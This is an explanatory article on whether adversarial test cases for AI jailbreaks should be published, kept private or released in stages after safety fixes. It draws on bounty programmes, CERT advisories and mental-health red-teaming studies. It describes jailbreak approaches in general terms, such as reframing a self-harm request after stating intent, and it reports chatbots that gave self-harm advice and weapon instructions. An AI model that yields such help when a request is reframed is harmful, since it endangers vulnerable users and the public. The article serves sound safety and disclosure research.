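# Disclosing adversarial test cases after safety fixes to AI models

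## What a safety fix is and what disclosing its tests means

An AI model sometimes does what its developer, the organisation that trained it, meant it to refuse. Once the developer learns of such a failure, it usually issues a safety fix, a change to the model or to the filters around it that should stop the behaviour. The developer tests the fix on adversarial test cases, prompts or conversations built to trigger the failure. Deployers, the organisations that build products on models they did not train, depend on the result. In June 2026, deployers of Claude Fable 5 could read in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter blocked a reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic did not publish the test prompts behind the figure. Deployers had to trust the figure or write their own tests. Developers and outside researchers disagree about whether such prompts should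 become public after a fix, stay private, or be released to different people at different times.

Most of the failures that these fixes address are jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one kind of request. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one, so a fix for it has to cover many more kinds of request.

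### Kinds of fix and where they take effect

The most direct repair is to retrain the model. Refusal training teaches it to decline a kind of request, while unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a description that groups both as model-level changes, distinct from external tools. Retraining alters the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so every copy of the new weights includes the repair. Retraining can also disrupt behaviour unrelated to the fault.

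Developers can instead leave the model alone and add or retrain a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests or responses during the conversation. When the classifier on Fable 5 fires, the system passes the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a developer retrains a classifier. Staff rewrote the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still fired on harmful and dual-use biology. The work took several weeks. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and wanted to loosen the filter. In the company's own tests, the retraining cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Safety fixes often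 cause over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests, and sometimes developers intend it. Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably innocent, as a safety margin.

A quicker fix is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The change takes effect at the start of each conversation, but a persistent user may still get the model to violate the new instructions. Changing the system prompt in the developer's own chat application also has no effect on deployers that connect to the model directly and write their own instructions.

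Account-level monitoring happens even later, when the developer reviews many conversations for patterns of misuse and then warns or suspends the account. By then, the model may already have sent a harmful reply. Rerunning one prompt from a new account won't show whether the monitoring works.

One round of fixes often changes several of these layers. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of two OpenAI systems, and its findings led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and classifier training. Such changes are hard to tell apart from outside. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a researcher who meets a refusal in a closed system cannot easily tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model declined,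 or the user interface cut the answer short.

Where the model runs matters as much as which layer changes. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can change any layer for all users at once without announcing it. Anthropic at first planned to degrade Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival models, in a way that would "not be visible to the user", as reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company dropped the secrecy within days, after loud protest. A silent safety fix would work by the same means, although this plan was not meant to repair a jailbreak. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which is about reporting AI faults, points out that users of hosted services often cannot see which version they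 have, and that a fault may be impossible to reproduce once the company has repaired it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can release repaired weights but cannot change the copies people already have, and each copy stays unfixed until its user replaces it. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers do not protect these copies. Installed software has the same problem. *Why We Wrote This Guide*, from the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing-house for reports of software flaws, says that providers of hosted software can usually repair it quickly for most customers, whereas installed software stays unrepaired until somebody installs the patch. Some users of open-weight models will never replace their copies, and anyone who wants the unsafe behaviour has good reason to keep the old one.

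### What a test case contains

The prompt is only one part of a test case. Suppose that a reading club runs an assistant that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester finds that it does so when the user claims to have finished the book and asks for help with a summary. A usable test case would hold:

- the conversation, word for word;
- the target behaviour, here revealing the murderer;
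- the settings, such as the model version, the system prompt with the no-spoilers rule, the filters in force and whether web search was on;
- the number of attempts, say 50, each in a new conversation;
- the rule for judging, for instance that a reply fails if it names the murderer or describes a person whom only the murderer fits, while a hint about which chapter to reread does not count.

The bypass rate is the share of attempts in which the unsafe behaviour occurs. If 30 of the 50 attempts reveal the murderer before the fix and one does afterwards, the rate has fallen from 60% to 2%. A tester could also ask for a quiz about the plot instead of a summary. If the developer did not see that version while making the fix, it is a held-out variant. Running the original 50 attempts again on next year's model is a regression test, which checks whether an old failure has returned. A retest is a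 test of the repaired system by someone other than the developer.

Each part can change the result. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the user's location, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. The judging rule also affects what a test measures. *PatchBench* (2026) is a bank of test items for a research method that suppresses a behaviour by intervening in a model's internal activity. It pairs each prompt with the harmful answer that one model gave to it, and leaves out vague or merely suggestive answers because it is difficult to decide whether a repair has removed anything from a borderline answer. This makes the tests easier to judge, but they don't measure partial failures, which a deployer may well care about.

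### What to disclose, to whom and when

"Disclosing the tests" can mean anything from one sentence to a complete record. The table runs from least to most.

| What comes out | In the reading-club example |
|---|---|
| That a flaw existed | The assistant sometimes gave away endings |
| Its severity | Low: little harm, though the trick takes no skill |
| The technique in general terms | Users claimed to know the ending already |
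| Summary results | 30 failures in 50 attempts before the fix, 1 in 50 after |
| Redacted prompts | The conversation, minus the sentences that did the work |
| Full prompts | The whole conversation, with settings and judging rule |
| Prompts with model outputs | The conversation and the replies that named the murderer |

The danger does not rise evenly along this scale. A skilled reader may be able to rebuild a prompt from a general description, while a set of redacted prompts may be useless to both attackers and testers. At the far end, the outputs can be dangerous even if the prompts are withheld, because weapon instructions can do harm on their own. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. A technique that is widely available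 online scores high on the last measure, so publishing a full prompt would raise the jailbreak's severity, at least until the fix is in place everywhere.

The possible recipients widen in a similar way, starting with the developer, which for a hosted model is the only party that can change the model itself. Other developers have an interest in the tests because the same technique often works on several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Governments can commission their own tests or issue warnings. Deployers vetted by the developer could check their own products and add filters. The public includes all the independent researchers who might improve the tests, and all the attackers. Leaving deployers out is also risky, since the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour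 attackers if deployers have no means to deal with it.

Disclosing test cases before the fix warns users early but gives attackers a working method. Disclosing them at the same time as the fix is safer for a hosted model, provided the fix works. Waiting for a period after the fix leaves time to catch a failed repair and lets slower deployers apply the fix. An open-weight model has no single fix date because its copies are updated at different times.

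CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows how these choices combine. The center described the two techniques in general terms without printing any prompts, listed the affected services and judged the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own. It told most of the vendors privately on March 6, 2025, seven weeks before it published the note on April 25, but gave X only 17 days' notice. The center stated in general terms that various vendors had changed their services. Of the seven vendors whose replies it lists, only DeepSeek had sent a statement, and DeepSeek disputed that the finding was an architectural flaw. A deployer could learn from the note that a problem existed, but very little about whether its own supplier had fixed it.

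### The model from software security

This practice comes from software, where it is called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, and publication follows a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University, has arranged such disclosures since 1988. The US defence research agency DARPA formed the original team after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. CERT/CC takes in reports, finds the affected vendors, helps them coordinate their fixes and publishes an advisory. During the embargo, the agreed period before publication, the parties may still tell others affected by the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say the embargo usually lasts a few months and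 stress that no single vendor can suppress a finding permanently. The system developed slowly, after long disputes between researchers and vendors, and CERT/CC staff still write that many of its controversies have no single right answer.

Two differences make it hard to carry the practice over to AI unchanged. The first is that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A known flaw in a given version of a conventional program is usually either present or gone, whereas a model's flaw appears at some rate and is more likely to appear at least once as attempts are repeated. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per attempt, the reading club's repaired assistant would have about a 64% chance of giving away the murderer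 at least once in 50 attempts. Somebody therefore has to decide what rate counts as fixed, and how many attempts to assume an attacker will make.

The other difference is that a fix seldom removes the underlying weakness. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty lines in ordinary software, but a model's openness to persuasion doesn't come from lines that someone wrote. An older policy paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly and make the system perform worse. More recently, AISI found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, even as safeguards improved, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Individual fixes can still be worthwhile,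 and Barton-Cooper and Gleave maintain that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But a test case can remain useful after the fix, because both attackers and testers can use it as a starting point for variations.

There are three views on this problem. Supporters of publication want the full test cases released once the fix is in place, so that anyone who relies on the fix can rerun them. CSET took an early step in this direction when it urged that disclosures do more to supply working exploits. Supporters of privacy would keep the prompts with the developer and its chosen testers, arguing that publication helps attackers and causes contamination, in which test cases end up in the training data of later models. Supporters of staged disclosure, including Barton-Cooper and Gleave, would withhold full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe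 their findings at a high level after a fix or an agreed delay.

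## The case for publishing the tests

Supporters of publication differ in how much they would release. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) released the most, in *JailbreakBench*. They complained that many jailbreak studies could not be reproduced, partly because researchers withheld their prompts, so they built an open repository. Each entry holds the prompts, the model's responses, a verdict on each response and the attack's settings. Chao and colleagues knew that other researchers withheld prompts for fear of misuse, but they expected the release to be "a net positive for the community", partly because developers could use the published attacks to train models to resist them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, repeats this argument. Within two months, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using parts of *JailbreakBench*.

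Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University are more cautious. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (2025), they describe getting several chatbots to give advice on self-harm and suicide. They withheld the full transcripts while developers worked on the problem, but hoped to release everything "once the test cases have been fixed".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would stop short of publishing full prompts. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. She asks why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". She objects to contracts that silence researchers, which is an argument against permanent secrecy but doesn't commit her to releasing prompts.

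### Checking the developer's figure

The simplest argument for releasing the prompts is that nobody can check a claim such as "blocked in over 99% of cases" without the cases. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, ten for each of 100 kinds of request, and ten get through. The developer can truthfully report that the fix blocks 99% of the tests, whether the ten failures are scattered across many kinds of request or all fall on one kind. In the second case, the fix blocked none of the tests of that kind.

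The figure also depends on who or what judges the responses. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges on 300 prompts and responses, taking the majority verdict of three experts as correct. The best judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, and a simple rule that looked for fixed strings of text agreed 56%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, missed 60.9% of the responses the experts counted as successful jailbreaks. A developer that relied on such a judge could report a far lower bypass rate than the experts would find in the same responses. The repository also pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so a tester can see whether a fix works only by over-blocking.

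Schoene and Canca's study is a useful example because they published only part of it. They wrote two test conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide. In both, the simulated user states an intention to harm themselves, then changes the apparent purpose of the question. They tested six chatbots: the paid and free versions of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi. Four failed the self-harm test. Paid ChatGPT and Perplexity also failed the suicide test, while Pi and free ChatGPT passed both. Schoene and Canca published the user's side of the two conversations, nine prompts in one and eleven in the other, but mostly summarised the replies. They also say they left out specific prompts for the strongest attacks. Researchers can ask for the transcripts if an ethics board approves.

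Even this partial release lets a reader find problems. Schoene and Canca write in the introduction that five of the six chatbots failed at least one test, but their results table lists only four. They count Claude as a failure on self-harm, although they report that it listed no explicit tools or methods, and they concede that they set no rigorous threshold for failure. A reader with the transcripts could decide whether Claude's replies were harmful, a question that the headline result alone would not have prompted.

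However, the printed prompts are not enough to replicate the tests exactly, because Schoene and Canca changed the wording slightly for some chatbots and stopped early when a chatbot kept refusing. A full test case would include those changes.

### Deployers' own systems

A deployer adds its own system prompt, tools and filters to a model, so the developer's test results may not hold for the finished product. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University, scored 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots on 22 safety criteria, using the chatbots' programming interfaces. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without a system prompt written with teenagers in mind and 24.9% with one. A badly written system prompt could presumably raise the rate. The developer can't measure these effects for every product that uses its model.

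The Northeastern results support the same conclusion. Paid ChatGPT failed both tests and free ChatGPT passed them, although both products nominally ran GPT-4o. The reason is unclear, partly because the free account switched to another model once it reached its usage limit. But a deployer that judged the two products by their model's name would have been wrong about one of them.

A deployer could write its own tests, but it would have to guess how the original attack worked. With the developer's test cases, it could run the known attack on its own product before and after installing the fix. This is a reason to give deployers the tests, which a developer could do privately. Publication matters most for small deployers, which a developer is less likely to vet for private access and which may not know that such access exists.

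### Later versions and other developers

Public tests also let people outside the company check whether an old failure has come back. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues reran four published sets of mental-health tests on newer models and thanked the original researchers for making the prompts public. One set was the pair of Northeastern conversations, each of which they ran 100 times per model. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 all gave safe responses in nearly every case.

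Another set of prompts, from a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, produced a much more worrying result. On its ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 gave harmful responses 12% of the time. The rate was 44% for GPT-5.1, a later version, and 29% for GPT-5.2. A regression test should catch this kind of change, and people outside OpenAI could catch it because they had the same prompts for all three versions.

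There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, whose own mental-health chatbot had the lowest overall rate of harmful responses on that set. The authors also tested the models through programming interfaces without a system prompt, so the rates do not reflect ChatGPT as most people use it. But because the prompts are public, a sceptic can run them and check whether the ranking holds.

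Publication can also warn developers whom nobody has contacted. The same Northeastern conversations worked on products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, which suggests a shared weakness. Schoene and Canca notified those four companies. They did not list DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, as notified, but once the conversations were public, Stamatis and colleagues could try them on those two companies' models.

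Private reporting can leave such companies out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may report a universal jailbreak to a second developer. They propose a clearing-house that would privately alert all affected developers. If one existed and worked, there would be much less need to publish prompts to warn them.

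### Pressure to fix

A developer can ignore a private report more easily than a test that customers and journalists can run. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several dangerous responses, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, because a record that the developer knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence.

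It is hard to say whether publicity had this effect in the Northeastern case, because accounts of what the companies did conflict. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* (2025), dated July 31, reported that after several attempts to contact the companies, the researchers had received only automated acknowledgements and no company had followed up. The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), a Los Angeles Times report reprinted two days later, said that the researchers had told the companies immediately and that the companies had changed their models so that the same prompts now ended any talk of self-harm.

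Both accounts could be true, because a developer can change a hosted model without answering emails. But neither specifies which part of the system changed or gives a bypass rate, and the September version of the paper still describes the problems as "in the process of being resolved". OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper only that the company was working with mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses. If the newspaper's order of events is right, the first changes followed a private report, so the case is weak evidence that publication leads to fixes.

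Research on ordinary software offers better evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined vulnerability reports from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to study how disclosure affected how quickly vendors released patches. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a constant 1% chance each day of patching an undisclosed flaw, and disclosure raised that to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Vendors of open-source software also released patches faster than vendors of closed software.

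The flaws in that study date from the early 2000s, and practice has changed since. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces a random sample of 312 Java-related flaws out of 735 reported after 2017, and finds that most vendors released a fix before announcing the flaw. In those cases the announcement cannot have sped up the fix, although the prospect of an announcement may have.

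The result may also not apply well to AI models, mainly because of timing. Arora and colleagues measured how disclosing a flaw affected a patch that the vendor had not yet released. Publishing adversarial test cases after a safety fix comes too late to speed up that fix. It can help only if the developer expects publication and works faster beforehand, or if the tests show that the fix failed and the developer has to try again.

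The release of a software patch is also visible and dated, so researchers can measure how long it took, but a silent change to a hosted model gives them no date to use. Haste could even make the repair worse. Anthropic took several weeks to retrain its biology classifier, while a filter that matches a few known prompts takes much less work. A developer under pressure to act quickly will probably choose the filter, and a study that measured only the days to the first fix would count this as a success.

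### Blocking the prompts or repairing the cause

The main objection to publication is that if customers and journalists judge a developer by a public list of prompts, the developer gains most by blocking those prompts, whether or not it fixes the underlying weakness.

Some evidence suggests that repairs do stop short in this way. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes how Schoene and Canca tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions about a year after their first study. Most models now resisted repeated attempts to get past their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. But the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions, and the chatbots gave detailed advice on subjects such as eating disorders and drug use. Schoene said of the better safeguards, "They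 could do that for substance use, eating disorders or anything else."

The repairs therefore seem to have gone further than the original prompts, since new attempts on the same two subjects also failed, but they did not extend to neighbouring subjects. The original paper was not solely responsible for what the repairs covered or left out, because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to concentrate on suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, and other lawsuits followed.

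The results from Stamatis and colleagues are more worrying because they suggest gaps within the repaired subjects as well. GPT-5.1 passed almost every run of the Northeastern conversations but gave harmful responses to 44% of the other group's prompts on self-harm and suicide. Part of the difference may come from the tests' standards, since one measured whether a response gave enough information to answer the dangerous question and the other whether it was potentially harmful. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the first result would have thought too highly of the model.

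Supporters of publication reasonably reply that secrecy doesn't prevent a narrow repair. A developer that receives a private report can still block only the prompts in that report, and fewer people can notice. Publication at least lets other researchers write variations on the known cases. Chao and colleagues never meant their list to be final. They invited new attacks and said that a proper test of a defence needs attacks designed for that defence, because attacks carried over from an unprotected model can understate how often the defence fails.

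The reply depends on somebody doing this work and on the developer acting on the results. After the follow-up study, Schoene and Canca said they had contacted the companies repeatedly and again received no response.

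## The case for keeping the tests private

Nearly everyone accepts secrecy before a fix. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more openness, say a researcher cannot safely post a powerful jailbreak while it still works, because bad actors could use it to collect dangerous information. Schoene and Canca held back their transcripts for a similar reason. The dispute is over whether to publish the tests after the fix. Supporters of keeping them private think much of the danger remains, and that publication would also spoil the tests.

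### Dangers that remain after a fix

After one developer fixes its model, the same prompt may still work on another company's model, or on the fixed model with a few changes in wording. Attackers can also combine old techniques into new ones. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Supporters of keeping the tests private can argue from this that each published prompt gives attackers more material to combine. But the finding also suggests that attackers already have plenty of material, so one more prompt might make little difference.

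Hazardous outputs are a reason to keep a test case private even after its prompt stops working, because retraining the model or adding a filter doesn't remove answers that somebody has already copied. In the bounty for biological jailbreaks described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher must get the model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, so the submissions that earn the largest rewards are also the most dangerous to publish.

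Publishing the prompts of a biological test without the outputs removes less of the danger than it seems to. A usable test case includes the rule for judging answers, and in the reading-club example that rule names the murderer. A rule for judging whether a weapons answer is accurate would probably contain much of the correct answer. The questions may also show a novice which steps experts consider important. Anyone with an unrepaired copy of an open-weight model might be able to use the prompt to produce the missing answers.

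Some readers would probably misuse published test cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models to get help with weapons, explosives and attack plans. These reports are evidence of interest in jailbreaking, but not that published test cases have helped anyone.

The argument is much weaker for many other test cases, including the ones behind the 99% figure for Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, some much less capable, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had given access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work". If that is right, the outputs gave attackers nothing new, and Anthropic needs another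 reason to withhold the tests. It could argue that the prompts might help someone develop a more serious jailbreak.

Hazards can also fade over time. Anthropic illustrates its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to this flaw at the time, when no other tool could find it, would have scored as severe. A jailbreak that did so today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Software flaws become less useful to attackers as people patch them. Instructions for a biological weapon don't become less useful in this way, so the case for permanent secrecy is much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

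### Keeping a test useful

A tester can reuse a secret prompt on later versions of a model, just as a teacher can reuse an exam that no student has seen. The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, bases its case for privacy on this reusability. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) write that publishing test prompts "undermines their effectiveness by enabling adversarial optimization against them". A developer could tune a model until it passes the known prompts without making it safer in general.

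This can also happen by accident, when published tests end up in the training data. Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* draws on an experiment with one published prompt. It describes public safety prompts as "high-risk artifacts" and warns testers to distinguish "between learning the rule and recognizing the prompt". A model that has only learned to recognise the prompt will pass the test but may still fail when a user words the request differently.

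Aithos Foundation's advice is milder than the title about public view suggests. It advises developers to keep published prompts out of training wherever possible, and testers to add paraphrases and unpublished tests. A tester could follow all of this advice and still publish some prompts, as long as others stayed secret.

Keeping the prompts private makes them less likely to enter training data by accident and stops rival developers from training on them. But the developer already has the prompts, so secrecy doesn't prevent a narrow fix that covers only those cases, as supporters of publication point out. A tester needs cases the developer hasn't seen to detect such a fix, so a bounty submission can't serve this purpose once the researcher has sent it in.

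### What the bounty agreements cover

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bug bounties for biological jailbreaks have the clearest rules on secrecy. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), also included chemistry.

Anthropic runs its bug bounty programme through HackerOne. The terms dated March 16, 2026 offer up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $15,000 in 2024. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose the test questions, details of the filters, or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". The agreement therefore still binds them after a fix, and the published terms give no end date for it. Anthropic keeps the right to publish whatever researchers submit.

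Anthropic's only stated purpose for the agreement is to protect the programme's confidentiality, which doesn't explain why a repaired flaw should stay secret. A better reason may be that participants sometimes test filters the company has not launched yet, and their reports could reveal how those filters work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions in a new chat without setting off its moderation. The disclosure rule was "All prompts, completions [the model's replies], findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

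On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It added GPT-5.6 and planned to end testing of GPT-5.5 on July 27. Participants still sign an NDA, but the July announcement does not specify what it covers. Neither the April page nor the July one mentions an end date for the NDA or an exception for repaired flaws, though the contract itself may contain one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) treat both companies' agreements as indefinite.

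Anthropic is much more open about other kinds of flaw. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they find through its bounty for ordinary security flaws, although it asks them to wait for its written confirmation. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. People who use it may tell other affected developers and publish the finding once the timing suits Anthropic, but the company doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why these terms differ from those for other jailbreaks, because Anthropic set up the channel after US export controls had led it to suspend the model days after launch. The terms may also differ because people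 can patch software flaws but not weapon instructions.

Google doesn't pay for jailbreak reports. In October 2025 it launched a reward programme for AI flaws, with up to $20,000 for attacks such as changing another user's account or data. It left jailbreaks out because such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as the company is quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google has also said that fixing these faults takes long-term work across several disciplines, a claim Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute.

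Google asks people to report jailbreaks through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button, which produced no acknowledgement, and a form for reporting unlawful content, which came with no promise of action. Neither let them describe both the jailbreak method and the response it produced.

Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks too, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Such programmes accept conventional security flaws, for example a way into other users' accounts. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a separate email address, the one from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Although these exclusions don't oblige anyone to stay silent, they leave researchers with no agreed date for a fix, and so no obvious point at which it becomes responsible to publish.

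### Whom the secrecy protects

Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that NDAs address a serious risk, but they argue that the agreements go much further than the risk requires and benefit developers' reputations more than public safety. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing even after it has been fixed.

Disclosing a repaired jailbreak may also be expensive if someone sues. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI, then backed away from it after a public outcry. This is good evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but it doesn't show that the worry leads OpenAI to hide jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave document no case in which a developer kept a repaired jailbreak secret to protect its reputation, though an effective NDA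 would make such a case very hard to find.

The wording of the agreements supports the critics better than the companies' motives do. Hazardous outputs are a good reason to withhold a model's answers, and often the prompts, but not to stop a researcher from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and that the developer took two months to fix it. Yet OpenAI's rule covers all "findings", and Anthropic's covers any information about the programme that the company has not expressly exempted.

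Secrecy also leaves developers to judge their own failures. Anthropic awards bounties at its own discretion, using an unpublished rubric. For example, when a researcher posted what they called a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one. In the company's view, the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, whereas a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

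Anthropic may well be right about that case, since the filters that guard against the worst uses of Fable 5 are separate from the model. But its definition excludes much of what researchers call jailbreaks. Outsiders can't judge whether a particular finding fits the definition unless they see the prompts and replies, and they never see them in the biological programme.

Anthropic's answer to the complaint about grading is a shared severity scale that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft allows the calculated score to be raised if the real danger seems greater, but not lowered, which would make it harder to play down a serious finding. However, the draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, and researchers still send their reports to Anthropic for review.

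Secrecy also counts as protection on this scale, since a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers can obtain it. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to act, but as a record of how badly the safeguards failed, the score would understate the failure for a developer that keeps its researchers quiet.

Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It says it wants to work with its partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious actors can use them. If it keeps these promises, at least one outside body will know about the worst failures, but deployers will learn no more than they do now.

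Some researchers will not report jailbreaks if they have to keep them secret. Many people who find jailbreaks already post them on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They also describe a largely critical reaction to the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers. One commenter with a strong interest in the subject wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". We can't estimate from a few forum comments how many skilled people stay away. Still, Anthropic has acknowledged a related danger, that without legitimate and well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

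Anthropic gives researchers outside the bounties ways to report jailbreaks. Its security policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from its programme but gives an email address for reporting them. The forum survey *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* also describes a public form that the company announced in May 2025 for reporting universal jailbreaks, with no promise of payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak, at least if "nowhere" is meant literally.

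They have a stronger case on safety. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its security policy, but it is unclear whether that includes work on jailbreaks, which the policy puts out of scope. The bounty agreement also doesn't bind people who never signed it. If one of them finds the same jailbreak independently, Anthropic's agreement with the first researcher won't stop that person from publishing the prompt.

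## The case for staged disclosure

Even a jailbreak covered by an NDA can become public at any time and catch everyone unprepared. Supporters of staged disclosure prefer a planned release, in which the people who must fix the flaw or check the fix get the full prompts first, and everyone else is told more as the danger falls. A developer needs the exact conversation and settings to reproduce a jailbreak. A school choosing between two chatbots has much less use for the conversation, but it would like to know that a serious flaw existed, how long the fix took and how often the attack still works.

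The approach grew out of proposals for better fault reports. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting software's coordinated disclosure to AI and extending it beyond security vulnerabilities. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that a report about a model's outputs include how often the relevant prompts produce them. A bypass rate like this is useful to nearly every recipient and gives attackers no prompt to copy, so there is little reason to withhold it once a fix is in place.

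### From Amazon's report to the public notice

The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 went through most of these stages in about three weeks, though nobody had planned them. Amazon's researchers were the first to have the prompts and the model's replies, which included one piece of exploit code. By June 12, three days after the launch, the US government knew of their report and had imposed export controls on the model. In its account, Anthropic doesn't explain how the report reached officials or whether they saw it before the company did.

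Anthropic then reviewed the report and its evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners, and trained the new classifier. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. It is unclear whether they used Amazon's prompts or wrote their own.

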